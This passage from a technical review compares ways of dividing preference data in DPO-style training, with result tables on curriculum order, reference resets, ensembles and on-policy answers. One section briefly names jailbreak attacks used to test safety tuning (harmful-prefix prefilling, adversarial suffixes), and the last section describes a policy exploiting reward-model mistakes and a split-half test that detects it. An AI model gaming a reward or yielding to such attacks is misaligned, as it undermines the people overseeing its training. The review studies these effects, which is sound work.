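| Base, after supervised fine-tuning | AlpacaEval | 18.2 | 27.7 | 27.3 |
| Base, after supervised fine-tuning | Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 20.2 | 21.3 |
| Instruct | AlpacaEval | 40.3 | 42.8 | 43.5 |
| Instruct | Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 32.4 | 34.7 |

The gain was large for the base model and small for the instruct model, where the hard update had no effect on the Arena-Hard score. The AlpacaEval scores above are corrected for answer length. Without the correction, the hard update's lead on the instruct model grows from 2.5 to 9.3 points, which suggests that TR-DPO made the answers longer. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so small differences in training or judging could have affected the comparison.

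A soft update of 80% after every step keeps the reference nearly identical to the current model, so every margin stays close to zero and every pair keeps a gradient weight of about 0.5. Because almost nothing ties the model to a fixed reference, the learning rate and the number of steps are the main limits on how far it moves. The strong results for the base model suggest that ordinary DPO had kept it too close to its starting point.

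The hard updates at 32 steps amount to about 14 resets in a run, against one in sDPO. For a comparison with fewer resets, there are results for a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data. A run takes about 1,256 steps, and GPT-4 compared the answers to 500 prompts with those of ordinary DPO:

| Steps between resets | Resets per run | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19 | 29.6% | 51.0% |
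| 128 | 9 | 39.8% | 40.0% |
| 256 | 4 | 41.0% | 35.0% |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8% | 34.6% |

One or two resets helped a little, and 19 clearly hurt. The difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 points here, so a lead of 8 points is only moderately strong evidence. The paper also reports a second result for the same setting with two resets, where the lead was 3 points (39.8% to 36.8%). On summaries, resetting every 512 steps won 49.4% to 41.0% with a 6.9-billion-parameter model but lost 42.0% to 45.6% with a 12-billion-parameter one.

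These results don't contradict those from Kim and colleagues' random split, which also reset the reference model without sorting the data. Kim and colleagues tested the resulting model only on multiple-choice questions, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues had a judge compare answers that models wrote. A reset could improve written answers without changing multiple-choice scores.

TR-DPO offers the best evidence that changing the reference model reduces over-optimisation. Its models got better ratings than ordinary DPO models at the same KL divergence. They also gave a higher probability to both the chosen and the rejected answers in the dialogue data, so less probability had moved to answers outside the data. In a toy problem with nine possible answers and one preference pair, ordinary DPO moved probability to answers outside the pair, while TR-DPO moved it to the chosen answer. But the experiments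 don't compare results on training pairs and held-out pairs, so they don't show whether changing the reference model reduces overfitting.

### What counts as an easy pair

Training with DPO on easy pairs before hard ones is an older idea than sDPO. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023), Xu, Rosset and colleagues built pairs from the answers of stronger and weaker models, such as GPT-4 and InstructGPT, and explored a curriculum that started with easy pairs. Later work has defined "easy" in several ways. For image generators, *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) treats a pair as easy if a reward model ranks the two images far apart. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) uses the gap between the ratings that come with the dataset, which takes no computation. A measure such as the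 DPO loss takes more because a model has to process every pair.

A pair can be easy by one of these definitions and hard by another. Its two answers may have very different ratings, which makes the pair easy by that measure, while the model in training still gives the worse answer a higher probability. sDPO uses the model's own ranking, but only to order whole sources.

Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, resembles sDPO more closely. It starts with four ranked answers per prompt. Stage one pairs the best answer with the worst, stage two pairs it with the third best, and stage three with the second best. The reference model also changes between stages, so comparing Curri-DPO with ordinary DPO doesn't isolate the effect of order.

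### Separating order from the reference model

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) came closest to testing the components separately, in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took Llama, Qwen and Yi chat models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose safety training other developers had removed, and tuned them to refuse harmful requests. They pooled two public safety datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. They trained on about 7,400 of these.

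To rank the pairs, they had the untuned model answer each prompt and measured how similar its answer was to the safe and the unsafe one. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer was closer to the safe one. They compared five methods:

- **Ordinary DPO** shuffles the pairs and keeps the original reference model.
- **Sequential** training goes through the pairs from easy to hard with the original reference model.
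- **Competence sampling** draws each batch at random from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows until it contains all of them. The reference model stays the same.
- **Curri-DPO** here means three stages of increasing difficulty, with shuffled pairs inside each stage and a new reference model between stages.
- **Staged-Competence**, their own method, adds competence sampling inside each of these stages.

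Each method used the same β and, with one exception, the same number of training steps, equivalent to five passes over the data. Kumar and colleagues ran each of them three times per model. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Method | Reference model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Harmful answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Original | 86.2% | 23.5% | 34.6% |
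| Sequential | Original | 86.3% | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Competence sampling | Original | 86.2% | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Curri-DPO | New at each stage | 88.1% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Staged-Competence | New at each stage | 88.0% | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The harmful answers are responses to three sets of dangerous requests that differ from the training prompts. One of the two kinds of attack starts the model's answer with 20 tokens of a harmful reply, and the other adds a string of tokens designed to prevent a refusal.

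Order alone reduced harmful answers by about 4 points. Dividing the data into stages with a new reference model, with the pairs shuffled inside each stage, reduced them by about as much. Competence sampling with the original reference model reduced them more than either, and adding the stages to it reduced them by another 4 points. Adding stages to competence sampling helped in all three models, so the gain probably isn't specific to one of them.

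Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed with order or competence sampling but rose by almost 2 points with a new reference model. Competence sampling cut harmful answers by 40%, so a developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have missed this benefit.

This experiment also lacks a random split with a changing reference model, a run that was very informative for sDPO. Without it, we can't tell whether the gain from Curri-DPO comes from the sorting, the resets or a restart of the optimiser.

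The repeated runs show roughly how much results vary by chance. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation between runs of the same method ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points, depending on the model, while sDPO's lead over ordinary DPO was 0.92 points. The standard deviation was sometimes much larger for harmful answers. After ordinary DPO, Qwen gave harmful answers to 45.9% of the requests in one test set, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points.

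### Competence sampling uses hard pairs less often

Competence sampling changes how often training uses each pair as well as when. After a fraction $s$ of the training steps, the pool holds roughly the easiest $\sqrt{s}$ of the pairs, so half the pairs are in it after a quarter of the steps. If each batch is an even draw from the pool, a pair in the pool appears $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as often as it would with ordinary sampling. Give each pair a rank $d$ from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). It enters the pool at $s = d^2$, and its total number of uses, relative to the average pair, is

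$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d)$$

Over a run as long as five ordinary passes, training uses the easiest pairs about ten times, a pair of median difficulty five times, a pair at $d = 0.9$ once, and the hardest pairs almost never.

The method is therefore partly a form of data selection. Its advantage over sequential training, which uses every pair equally often, could come from this weighting. In the hardest pairs, the model's own answer resembles the unsafe one, and some of these pairs may be hard because the label is wrong or the difference between the answers is unclear. A run that used each pair as often as this method does, but in random order, would show how much the order contributes. Staged-Competence applies the same weighting inside each stage, so its advantage over Curri-DPO could also come from the weighting.

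### A smaller β could explain part of the gain

Kumar and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for all methods so that tuning differences would not distort the comparison. But resetting the reference model twice lets the model move further at the same β. In the idealised calculation, three stages change every log-ratio three times as much as one stage does. Staged-Competence ended with margins on held-out pairs about 2.5 times as large as ordinary DPO's, and it lowered the probability of unsafe answers by about three times as much. Both figures are close to the idealised factor of three, although the sampling method may also have contributed. The comparison lacks a run of ordinary DPO at β ≈ 0.033, which in the idealised calculation would produce the same change in one stage.

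The gain in held-out accuracy may have the same cause. Kumar and colleagues count a pair as correct if the tuned model gives the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one, without subtracting the reference model's log-ratio. Suppose the original model favours the unsafe answer by 20 in log-probability. A method that shifts the log-ratio by 15 towards the safe answer still gets the pair wrong, while one that shifts it by 30 gets it right. The second method scores better only because it moved the model further in the same direction.

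Moving further also had drawbacks. Staged-Competence lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with ordinary DPO, and HellaSwag accuracy by 3.2 points for Llama. With the Yi model, a fifth training pass per stage made answers slightly worse, which the team attributed to over-optimisation, so they cut training to four passes per stage. Ordinary DPO kept its five passes, so the staged method seems to have reached over-optimisation sooner, at least in this case.

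Staged-Competence also did well with less data. With 75% of the pairs, it matched or beat ordinary DPO trained on all of them, for both models tested. With 50%, it still did better with Llama but clearly worse with Qwen. These were single runs, and Kumar and colleagues didn't train ordinary DPO on the smaller sets, so staging may save less than 25% of the data. They also repeated the main comparison on about 36,000 training pairs from BeaverTails. Harmful answers from Qwen fell from 58.5% to 23.2%, but accuracy on held-out pairs rose only from 61.0% to 62.1%, so a better ability to rank unseen pairs explains little of the safety gain.

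### The comparisons side by side

None of these comparisons reports the same measure on training and held-out pairs for both methods, which is what a test of overfitting requires.

| Comparison | What varied | What stayed the same | Gap between training and held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: sDPO and ordinary DPO | Source order, stages, reference model | Starting model, pairs | Not measured; log-ratios on training pairs for sDPO only |
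| Kim and colleagues: sorted and random sDPO | Which pairs belong to which stage | Starting model, pairs, use of reference updates | Not measured |
| Yu and colleagues: three stages and one | Stages, reference model | Starting model, pairs, constant learning rate | Not measured |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues: TR-DPO and ordinary DPO | Reference model | Mixed data, one pass | Not measured; answer quality against KL divergence |
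| Kumar and colleagues: sequential and ordinary DPO | Order | Pairs, reference model, β, number of steps | Not measured; held-out accuracy only |
| Kumar and colleagues: competence sampling and ordinary DPO | Order, how often each pair appears | Reference model, β, number of steps | Not measured; held-out accuracy only |
| Kumar and colleagues: Curri-DPO and ordinary DPO | Order, stages, reference model | Pairs, β, number of steps | Not measured; held-out accuracy only |
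| Kumar and colleagues: Staged-Competence and Curri-DPO | Order and frequency of pairs inside each stage | Stages, use of reference updates, β | Not measured; held-out accuracy only |

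## Do other ways of dividing the data work better?

Developers can also train a separate model on each part of the preference data and combine the models, or divide only the prompts and have the model write new answers in each round. Both approaches have outperformed ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, but the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from dividing the data.

### Separate models that have to agree

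Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, proposed a parallel method called PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation). It has three steps:

1. Divide the preference pairs into L subsets of equal size that don't overlap.
2. Train one model on each subset with a slightly modified DPO loss. All the models share the same frozen weights, and each adds a small set of its own, called an adapter.
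3. For each possible answer to a prompt, take the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, then rescale these values so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, the combined model is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y\mid x) \propto \min_{\ell}\ \pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

where $\pi_\ell$ is the model trained on subset $\ell$. Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and the correction $\zeta_\ell(x)$ puts the models on a common scale. Leaving the correction aside, two models might combine like this:

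| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

B ranks first because it is the only answer that is reasonably likely under both models, even though it is not the most likely answer under either. Averaging the two models' probabilities would have tied A and B at 35%.

Disagreement between the models suggests that the data contain little information about an answer. If an answer appears in many comparisons, each subset contains a fair sample of them and the models reach similar estimates. If it appears in only one, only one model learns from that comparison. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, where one unlucky comparison makes a bad answer look best, PEPO would limit the error to one model, and the other models' estimates could rule the answer out. PEPO can't correct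 a bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as labellers favouring long answers, because every subset contains it and the models all learn it.

The modified loss adds a small positive number λ to each pair's margin, so the model needs to change less to fit the pair. In the theory, λ depends on the number of comparisons, and adding it treats an answer that won $w$ of $n$ comparisons as if its share of wins were $w/(n+2)$. An answer that won its only comparison then counts as winning 33% of the time instead of 100%, while 80 wins in 100 count as 78%. In the language-model experiments, λ was 0.1 for every pair, and changing it made little difference.

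### What the guarantee means

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only data that cover the answers of a good model, whereas guarantees for ordinary DPO require data that cover every possible model. They measure coverage with

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{good}}(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{good}}$ is the model one hopes to match and $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset. Suppose that three answers make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the data. For a model that always gives the most common answer, C is 1/0.5 = 2. For one that always gives the rarest, it is 1/0.01 = 100. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C. PEPO's bound uses the value for the good model, which is 2 if the good answer is the common one. The bound for DPO uses the worst value for any model, 100, because DPO may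 be fooled by a lucky win for the rare answer.

Two earlier variants of DPO have similar guarantees. One is χ²PO, which penalises movement away from the reference model more heavily, and the other adds a supervised fine-tuning term. Both require the developer to know $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, at least approximately, but this distribution is unknown for UltraFeedback because some of its answers come from proprietary models.

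The proof covers only the tabular case, with a finite list of prompts and answers and no generalisation from one to another. The required number of pairs also grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible answers, so the bound gives no usable figure for a language model.

The theorem also doesn't cover the number of models used in the experiments. For one pair of answers, the chance that the lowest of L models' estimates is too high is at most $e^{-2L/7}$, so the bound for three models is 42%. To keep all the combined estimates from being too high, with a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 32 models for a single prompt with 20 possible answers. In a toy experiment with one prompt and 20 answers, Barla and colleagues got the best results with three models. Adding models lowers the combined estimates but leaves each model with less data, and the theoretical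 bound on the squared error grows with L².

### PEPO's results and costs

The team tuned several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then judged each tuned model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts against those of the same model before tuning. With ordinary DPO, win rates rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply. With PEPO, they rose and levelled off, provided the data was split into three subsets for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model or two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Using more than two subsets lowered the win rates of both 7-billion-parameter models.

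PEPO also beat the two earlier variants, with each method judged at its best pass:

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, but they reflect only variation between prompts, because the team trained with a single random seed.

These curves are the most direct evidence that a method based on dividing the data limits over-optimisation, but they don't isolate the effect of the division. All runs used batches of 64 pairs, so with three subsets each adapter made a third as many updates per pass as the DPO model did. After three passes, an adapter had made as many updates as DPO makes in one, so its decline might have come later. An ensemble could also help without any division. A useful control would train three adapters on the full dataset in different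 random orders, for the same number of updates, and combine them in the same way. Barla and colleagues leave overlapping subsets to future work.

Each model also learns from less data: splitting UltraFeedback into three subsets gives each model about 20,000 pairs instead of 60,000. In the one-pass experiments on Llama-3.2-3B described earlier, held-out accuracy rose by about 2.4 points each time the data doubled. A cut of this size would therefore lower each model's accuracy by nearly 4 points, a loss that combining the models has to make up for.

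Training several models takes about the same total computation as training one, because each pair still goes through only one model per pass. One pass for Llama took 3.61 hours with a single model and 0.90 hours with four models on four processors. Using the models together takes more computation, because every adapter has to process every token. Sampling exactly from the combined distribution is slower still. One model proposes an answer, and the procedure accepts it with a probability that falls the more the other models disagree. In the table above, it would accept half the proposals. As training continued, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and an evaluation took about 80 hours on one processor.

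The main experiments therefore used an approximation that takes the lowest probability for each token instead of for each whole answer, which cut the evaluation to about 1.25 hours. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of training.

### New answers in every round

Snorkel AI divided prompts instead of pairs when it tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model in 2024. It took the UltraFeedback prompts without their answers and used a different 20,000 of them in each of three rounds. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a small model that compares answers, ranked them. Snorkel AI then used DPO to train the model on the best and worst answers to each prompt, and the updated model wrote the answers for the next round. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from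 14.7% to 30.2%. Snorkel AI does not explain why it divided the prompts or report testing the effect of doing so.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) divides the data the same way "to avoid overfitting". Its method, SPPO, also uses a different loss from DPO. SPPO estimates how often each answer beats the model's other answers to the same prompt, then raises the answer's probability if this win rate is above 50% and lowers it if it is below. Unlike DPO and IPO, it sets a target for each answer separately, not just for the gap between two answers.

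The paper also ran DPO and IPO on the same three portions. The AlpacaEval scores, corrected for answer length, were:

| After round | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 20.1 | 28.5 |

All three methods used the same division, so this comparison can't show whether the division reduces overfitting, but it does show that new prompts in every round are not enough to prevent a decline. The model carried into each new round had made only one pass through its portion of the data, so DPO and IPO got worse without seeing any pair twice. This makes drift a more likely cause than memorisation. The average length of the IPO model's answers, for example, grew by 63% between the first and third rounds.

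The scores also depend on the details of training. Snorkel AI's own model, trained with three rounds of DPO on the same base model and prompts, scores 26.4 on this measure, 4 points more than the DPO run in the table. *S-SPPO* (2026), a later variant, also divides the data three ways and gives the same reason, that this prevents overfitting.

Each round uses new prompts, but the model also writes new answers, PairRM labels them, and the previous round's model usually becomes the reference model. To test the effect of dividing the prompts, an experimenter could compare three rounds on different portions with three rounds on the same 20,000 prompts, with new answers each time. To test the effect of the new answers, the experimenter could have the original model answer all 60,000 prompts before training, then train on the same three portions.

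### When a model's own answers help

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared old and new answers directly. They trained models with DPO for two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's own answers (static data) or answers that the model had just written (on-policy data). PairRM labelled both kinds, so the labels followed the same preferences. These are the AlpacaEval scores, corrected for length:

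| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static | Static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, on-policy data improved Llama three times as much as static data did (9.5 points against 3.1), but improved Zephyr less than half as much (5.6 against 12.7). Llama had already been tuned extensively, while this version of Zephyr had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

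For Llama, a second round on static data (old answers) added 0.1 points, while a second round on new answers added 12.8. This supports the view that methods such as SPPO owe much of their gain to new answers.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model can't yet distinguish good answers from bad ones and rarely writes a good one, so it learns most from varied answers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already write good answers and gains more from comparing high-quality ones.

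To separate these qualities from who wrote the answers, they also trained Zephyr on Llama's answers, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama's answers added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's added 12.7. After a round on static data, Llama's answers added 8.6 points, while another static round added 3.0. This fits the explanation, but Zephyr's own answers added 12.5 points at that stage, so quality may not be the only reason on-policy data helps.

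They also propose a simple test for choosing which kind of data to use. PairRM compares the model's answers with the dataset's answers to the same prompts, and the developer trains on whichever kind wins more often. Before tuning, Llama's answers won 62% of the time, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Zephyr's rose to 66% after one static round. The test picked the better data in eight of the nine cases in the table. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when static data added 8.5 points and on-policy data 5.5. A simpler reading is that developers should train on the better answers. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answer matters most.

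Order mattered a great deal for Zephyr, which scored 33.3 with static data first and 22.2 with on-policy data first. Dividing training by who wrote the answers can therefore help, but not with every loss. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC, Llama scored 12.7 after a static round and an on-policy round, about half its score before any tuning.

### Later stages can erase earlier preferences

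Any method that trains one model on different data in sequence may weaken what it learned first. Bhandari and colleagues measured this in their two-stage experiments. The table gives the share of held-out pairs for the first goal on which the model had a higher log-ratio than before any tuning, so 50% means no overall change:

| First goal, then second goal | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
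| Harmlessness, then helpfulness (Anthropic) | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness (Anthropic) | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Verbosity, then coherence (HelpSteer2) | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherence, then verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Instruction-following, then honesty (UltraFeedback) | 85.1% | 87.8% |
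| Honesty, then instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The second stage lowered the figure in five of the eight cases, though never below 50%. With Anthropic's data, harmlessness training removed two thirds of the earlier gain in helpfulness, and helpfulness training removed a third of the earlier gain in harmlessness.

An average margin can hide this kind of loss. When training on PKU-SafeRLHF moved from helpfulness to harmlessness, the mean helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of improved pairs fell by 10 percentage points. A minority of pairs with large gains had raised the average. When training used Anthropic's data in the same order, the losses were largest on the pairs that the model had ranked most confidently after the first stage.

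To test whether the second stage directly opposes the first, Bhandari and colleagues compared the directions in which each goal's gradient would move the adapter weights. The directions were almost exactly at right angles in all eight cases, so direct opposition is an unlikely cause. Gradual drift and the absence of earlier pairs from the second stage fit the results better. The test covered only the adapter weights and used a small fixed sample for the earlier goal.

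The stages had different goals, so these figures don't predict how much a model would forget when trained on random chunks of one dataset. Random chunks contain the same mixture of goals, so the results should be closer to the UltraFeedback cases. The risk of forgetting is greater when each chunk comes from a separate source, as in sDPO. None of the experiments trained on both goals together from the start, so part of the loss may come from a conflict between the goals that would also affect mixed training. PEPO avoids this kind of forgetting because none of its models trains on a second subset.

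### Dividing data to detect over-optimisation

A developer can also divide preference data to measure over-optimisation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then tuned a language model against one reward model and scored its answers with the other.

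If the answers improve, both scores should rise. If the language model is exploiting mistakes specific to the first reward model, that model's score keeps rising while the other falls behind. In the experiments, the scores agreed early in training and separated later, and larger reward models were more robust. PEPO also uses disagreement between models trained on separate data, but it does so to choose answers.

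The split-half test works with real human labels, unlike a test with a gold reward model. It misses errors that all parts of the data share, as PEPO does, so agreement between the two scores doesn't prove that the answers are good.

The test also leaves each reward model with half the comparisons. Going by the measurements of Stiennon and colleagues, this lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. A developer could use the halves to find out how far training can safely go, then train the final reward model on all the data. That limit may differ slightly for the final reward model, since more comparisons generally reduce over-optimisation.
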